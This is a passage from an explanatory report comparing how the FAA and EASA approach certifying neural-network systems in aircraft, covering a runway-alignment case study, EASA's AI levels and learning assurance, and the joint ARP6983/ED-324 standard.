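| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

The study uses the network trained on all conditions, whose loss is four to six times higher at night than in other conditions. Night images made up about a quarter of the training set, so a lack of them does not seem to be the reason. The network trained only on night images did even worse.

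The study sets no limit on error, so it is impossible to say whether a loss of 15.7 is acceptable. Its example system requirement is that the unit "shall compute the angle" between the airplane and the runway centerline, with no required accuracy. An applicant would have to specify the accuracy before it could show intent or correctness. The images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so they provide no direct evidence about the views from the nose or the left wing.

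These gaps matter less for the study's main purpose, working out the form of the argument. For intent, the argument's premises require correct and complete requirements and training data that suit the expected operating conditions. For correctness, they cover the training process and tests of both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft. Testers of the final product must use different data from its developers, so that neither group can tailor its work to the other's.

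### Does the innocuity argument hold?

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, and the FAA calls it the "largest challenge for AI". Nobody can reliably divide a neural network into parts that serve a requirement and parts that do not, so Paul and colleagues reason from its possible failures. The developer must identify every way the network or its filter could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then address each one with a requirement on the unit itself or on the system that receives its output. If it has done both, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

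The conclusion follows only if the list of failures is complete. In a footnote, Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in the real world. They also say their own list is not exhaustive. The two network failures they list are errors caused by disturbances such as image noise, and inputs that differ from the training data. The FAA had planned to complete research by the end of 2025 to help designers account for unexpected behavior in trained networks.

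The team partly avoids the problem by defining a network failure broadly, as any output that could lead to a failure of the larger system, whatever the cause. A developer then doesn't need to predict why the network might go wrong, but the rest of the system has to catch every dangerous output.

The input filter can catch only some of them. The network performs worst on night images, but these are common in the training set, so a filter that looks for unfamiliar images should let them through. The training images show only one runway, so a strict filter might reject images of other runways, while a loose one might admit images that the network cannot interpret. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal input.

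The other safeguard is an alarm. The flight management system must announce a failure when the results from all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. Suppose the airplane is actually 1 meter to the right of the centerline and the units give the same readings for 10 cycles:

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit is wrong | 1 m | 1 m | 6 m | No |
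| Two units make the same mistake | 1 m | 6 m | 6 m | No |
| All three make the same mistake | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m | No |
| All three give different answers | 1 m | 6 m | −3 m | Yes |

In the first case, the flight management system could follow the majority, but the study does not specify a voting rule. In the second, following the majority would steer the airplane the wrong way. A stricter alarm that responded to any disagreement would catch both cases, but not the third, where the units agree.

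A shared mistake is plausible because all three cameras look at the same runway in the same light. The study does not require the networks to differ in design or training data, as the sign reader's two networks did. It also does not measure how often the units would be wrong at the same time.

Whether the system is safe enough could depend on that rate. Suppose each unit gives a dangerously wrong answer on one landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one landing in a billion. But if 1% of each unit's errors come from a cause that affects all three the same way, such as darkness, they will be wrong together on about one landing in 100,000.

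Even if the alarm works, it may not prevent an accident. The team's hazard assessment classifies losing steering data from all three units as catastrophic, just like misleading data. If the flight management system detects a disagreement and stops using the units, the failure is still catastrophic unless a pilot or a separate system can take over. One version of the design has no pilot, and the requirement covers only an announcement.

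Paul and colleagues present three units as a simple example and say other solutions are possible. They also list questions that researchers must answer before anyone can rigorously validate the approach, including how to estimate a network's probability of failure and how to test whether a data set represents real operating conditions. A level A applicant would need answers to both, whether it used the Overarching Properties or another method.

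## Where the FAA and EASA agree and differ

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the European Union, has said that it will not initially accept machine learning in items at level A or B. It would therefore rule out the runway-alignment system before considering an argument about innocuity. Unlike the FAA, EASA has published general objectives for lower levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach top-down and the FAA's bottom-up. These labels fit the order in which the agencies publish guidance, but they overstate the difference in how the agencies handle real applications.

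### EASA's roadmaps and AI levels

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, four years before the FAA, and a second in 2023. The plan runs in phases to 2035, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021). The main product so far is a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024. In it, EASA lists objectives it expects applicants to meet and suggests ways to meet some of them, but warns that the objectives are not yet definitive guidance and that following them does not guarantee approval.

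EASA groups systems by how much authority they have. Applied to systems from the previous section, its definitions would give:

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance to humans | A person makes the decisions and carries out every action, with support from the system | Collins's cruise-altitude function |
| 2: human–AI teaming | The system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time | The runway-alignment system with a pilot |
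| 3: advanced automation | The system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all | The runway-alignment system without a pilot |

These AI levels are separate from design assurance levels. The sign reader that warns a crew about a holding line is at AI level 1 because the crew does the braking, and its assurance level is C. If it braked automatically, it would move to AI level 2, but its assurance level could stay at C.

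### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Like the FAA, EASA considers conventional development assurance inadequate for a learning process. It proposes adding learning assurance to this, planned actions that show, with enough confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, generalize (perform well on data it has not seen) and be robust (keep performing when conditions vary).

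Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from system requirements to detailed design and back up through tests at each stage. EASA draws neural network development as a W because developers build and check the network twice. They first prepare the data, train the model and verify it. Then they implement the model on the aircraft's hardware, verify it again and integrate it into the system. Conventional standards still apply to everything around the network. EASA worked out this process in a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft.

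Several objectives address problems that came up with the sign reader. Objective DA-04 requires applicants to write quality requirements for all their data, covering its origin, labeling, accuracy, completeness and relevance to the intended use. The training, validation and test sets must be independent of one another, though EASA might tolerate some overlap at low criticality. DA-03 requires applicants to define the network's operating conditions, which can include details such as blur from a vibrating camera. The sign reader's requirements for weather, time of day and distance are examples of such conditions. EASA expects industry standards to refine the method, so applicants still have no general test for whether their data is complete enough.

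Objective LM-04 calls for quantified limits on how much worse a network might perform on new data. The simplest limit comes from testing alone. If a network's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers all n independent test cases correctly is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 3,000 images therefore supports an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take three million images.

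That calculation assumes the test images are independent and come from the same range of conditions as real flights. Three thousand consecutive video frames from one landing would be much weaker evidence. A limit calculated for LM-04 is therefore no more reliable than the data collected for DA-04. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine varied tests with theoretical analysis, such as measures of the model's complexity.

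EASA also requires explainability, the ability to give people useful information about how a system produces its results. Engineers and investigators need technical detail, while pilots need information they can understand and use in time. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that classified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed a Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A map of the pixels that most affected the answer could help an engineer find that fault, but it would be less useful to a pilot, who mainly needs to know whether to look for a helicopter. Where developers cannot explain a network well enough, EASA expects other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

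### Limits on criticality

EASA says it is excluding levels A and B at first because operators have little experience with these methods and nobody has yet established how to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA will initially accept only level D for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabeled data.

Another restriction affects the two-network sign reader, whose designers lowered both networks from level C to level D because a monitor compares their outputs. EASA says developers should not reduce the assurance level of items inside an "AI/ML constituent", a group of hardware and software items that supports one function and includes a trained model. The two networks perform one function, so they seem to belong to the same constituent. If so, both would have to meet level C, which the design was meant to avoid. The designers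 could argue that each network is a separate constituent, but EASA would have to agree.

### EASA's rules and first approvals in 2026

EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

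EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the general specifications for 2027. Rules for the areas of aviation named in the EU's AI Act are due the same year, and rules for other areas, such as airports, are due in 2028. The consultation on the second proposal, which the plan set for the first quarter of 2026, is already late.

EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit logic or knowledge). The comment period ended on August 12. Guidance on level 3 will have limited use for large aircraft while levels A and B remain closed, because a system that flies without human supervision will often be critical to safety. It could be useful sooner for small drones, whose failures may put fewer people at risk.

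EASA started earlier and has given applicants more to read, but its first approvals also seem to be taking longer than expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA was handling several applications and that the first approvals should come by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warnings as the likely first use, followed by the detection of other aircraft. Daedalean had planned to certify its traffic-detection system at level C in 2023. As of December 2026, no public record appears to show that EASA has approved any of these systems.

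### How different the two approaches are

Both agencies settle the details project by project. EASA uses special conditions and Certification Review Items, which play a similar role to the FAA's issue papers and can cite EASA's concept paper. Daedalean reports that in April 2022 it received an issue paper from the FAA and a Certification Review Item from EASA, both for traffic detection. Both agencies also begin with fixed models of limited criticality. EASA has set an explicit ceiling at level C, while the FAA plans to start with less critical systems and move up.

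Much of the evidence they want also overlaps. Most of the FAA's six characteristics of a trained model have rough counterparts in EASA's guidance:

| FAA characteristic | Closest match in EASA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Precision | Performance targets, checked on independent data |
| Behavior inside and outside intended conditions | Defined operating conditions (DA-03) and detection of unfamiliar inputs |
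| Expected error | Quantified limits on error with new data (LM-04) |
| Sensitivity | Robustness to small changes in the input |
| Data completeness | Complete and representative data (DA-04) |

The agencies differ more on how much weight to give the development process. EASA has objectives for each stage of the W, from planning to implementation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the planned industry standard focuses too much on that process and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. Its concern is reasonable, because a developer can document its data and training carefully and still produce a poor network. But testing alone is not enough at levels A and B, so evidence about how the developer built the model matters more there. An applicant at those levels would probably need evidence about both the process and the finished model.

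EASA also puts more emphasis on explainability, which it calls a key property of any safety-related AI system. The FAA acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that this assumption does not carry over easily to AI. But its six characteristics include no separate requirement for explanations. At least at low criticality, the FAA might therefore be more willing than EASA to approve a network that performs well in tests but whose outputs nobody can explain.

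Some other differences are mostly about language. EASA writes about trustworthy AI and human–AI teaming, while the FAA avoids mentioning trust in AI and says that AI cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the practice of coordinating a flight crew. Yet EASA also leaves a person accountable for the operation at AI levels 1 and 2. The difference still has practical effects, since EASA has written specific human-factors objectives for AI and the FAA relies mainly on its ordinary human-factors methods.

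The FAA and EASA differ on ethics because their authority differs. The FAA considers bias only where it affects safety. EASA asks every applicant for an ethics-based assessment, including whether the system uses extra energy, what new skills people need to work with it and whether they might lose existing ones. Some of these questions have little to do with aircraft safety, but loss of skills affects it because a pilot may need to take over. The FAA could address that loss through training and human factors.

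EASA also has a stronger legal reason than the FAA to write general rules. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA's proposed specifications respond to the Act's requirements (EASA, 2026). The FAA has no comparable law to implement. The Act is only part of the explanation, because EASA published its first roadmap more than a year before the European Commission proposed it.

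### Shared research and the joint standard

The FAA has already used the W-shaped process, EASA's central idea, in research with Daedalean on a neural network that guides an aircraft to a runway. The research gave the agency experience with the process on a realistic system, but it does not commit the FAA to accepting the process as a means of compliance.

The main attempt at a common method is ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing through a joint committee that includes regulators. It would fill the gap between system-level standards and those for software and hardware. Developers would follow it to define, train and verify the model, then use DO-178C to develop the onboard software. After integrating the model into a larger system, they would also have to check that it still performs as it did after training.

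In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described a draft limited to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled data before it enters service. The draft covered both aircraft and air traffic systems, but went no higher than level C for aircraft. It left out information security and human factors. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. A second was planned for March 2026, and publication was due in June.

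The committee missed that date. In its June annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and its *WG-114* page gave a new target of December 31, 2026. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have recognized the standard, and neither could fully do so before seeing the final text.

Both agencies also have reservations about the standard. The FAA is concerned about process, while EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its own rules. EASA also wants it to keep covering air traffic systems and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. Even if both agencies accept the standard, manufacturers would have a shared technical core but not a single approval process, because applicants in Europe would still need separate evidence on human factors and ethics.

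### When one authority must validate the other's approval

A manufacturer that sells an aircraft in both markets needs the approval of both agencies. One certifies the design, and the other validates the certification under the US–EU Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement, which exists partly to avoid repeating work. Validation is easier for conventional software because both agencies accept the same standard, but the first agency's approval of a neural network might depend on an issue paper that the second agency had no part in writing.

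Suppose the FAA accepted the two-network sign reader for an American aircraft, with each network at level D. EASA could object to the lower level and ask for evidence suited to level C. It could also ask where the training images came from, who labeled them and how the developer kept the test images separate. If the company had not kept those records, it might have to collect new data and train the networks again. Retraining would produce a new model, which the FAA would then have to assess.

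Getting FAA approval might be easier if EASA had already approved the system. The FAA could ask for more measurements of the finished networks, such as their sensitivity to small changes in an image, but the company could run those tests late in the project, when missing records would be hard to reconstruct. A company that plans to sell in both markets therefore has good reason to follow EASA's data objectives from the start, even if it applies to the FAA first.

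Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly advise companies to build machine-learning components as modules that can satisfy the stricter agency. They warn that duplicated work could make the technology too expensive to use. They give no cost estimates, and their employers would benefit from a simpler process. But the risk is plausible for a minor advisory function that saves only a little fuel or computing power. They recommend that the agencies agree on common issue papers or special conditions and review some pilot projects together.

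After their annual safety conference in June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to harmonize approval routes for advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems, with regular reviews by senior leaders. Ryan's (2026) description of these general commitments, in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, does not mention a common method for machine learning.

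### The three-to-five-year estimate

In 2024 the FAA estimated that harmonized methods for highly critical learned AI would take three to five years, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2029. The earlier date now looks very unlikely, because the joint standard goes no higher than level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that its committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

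Mid-2029 is still possible, but the committee would have to work much faster. It began in 2019, so its first issue will have taken about seven years even if it meets the new deadline. It plans a second issue covering more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but that would not by itself extend the standard to the higher levels. Documents due in June 2027 include examples of use and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

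Researchers could find a convincing method for level A sooner than a committee can standardize it. But the method would be harmonized only if both agencies accepted it, and they do not yet appear to have recognized a common method even for level D.
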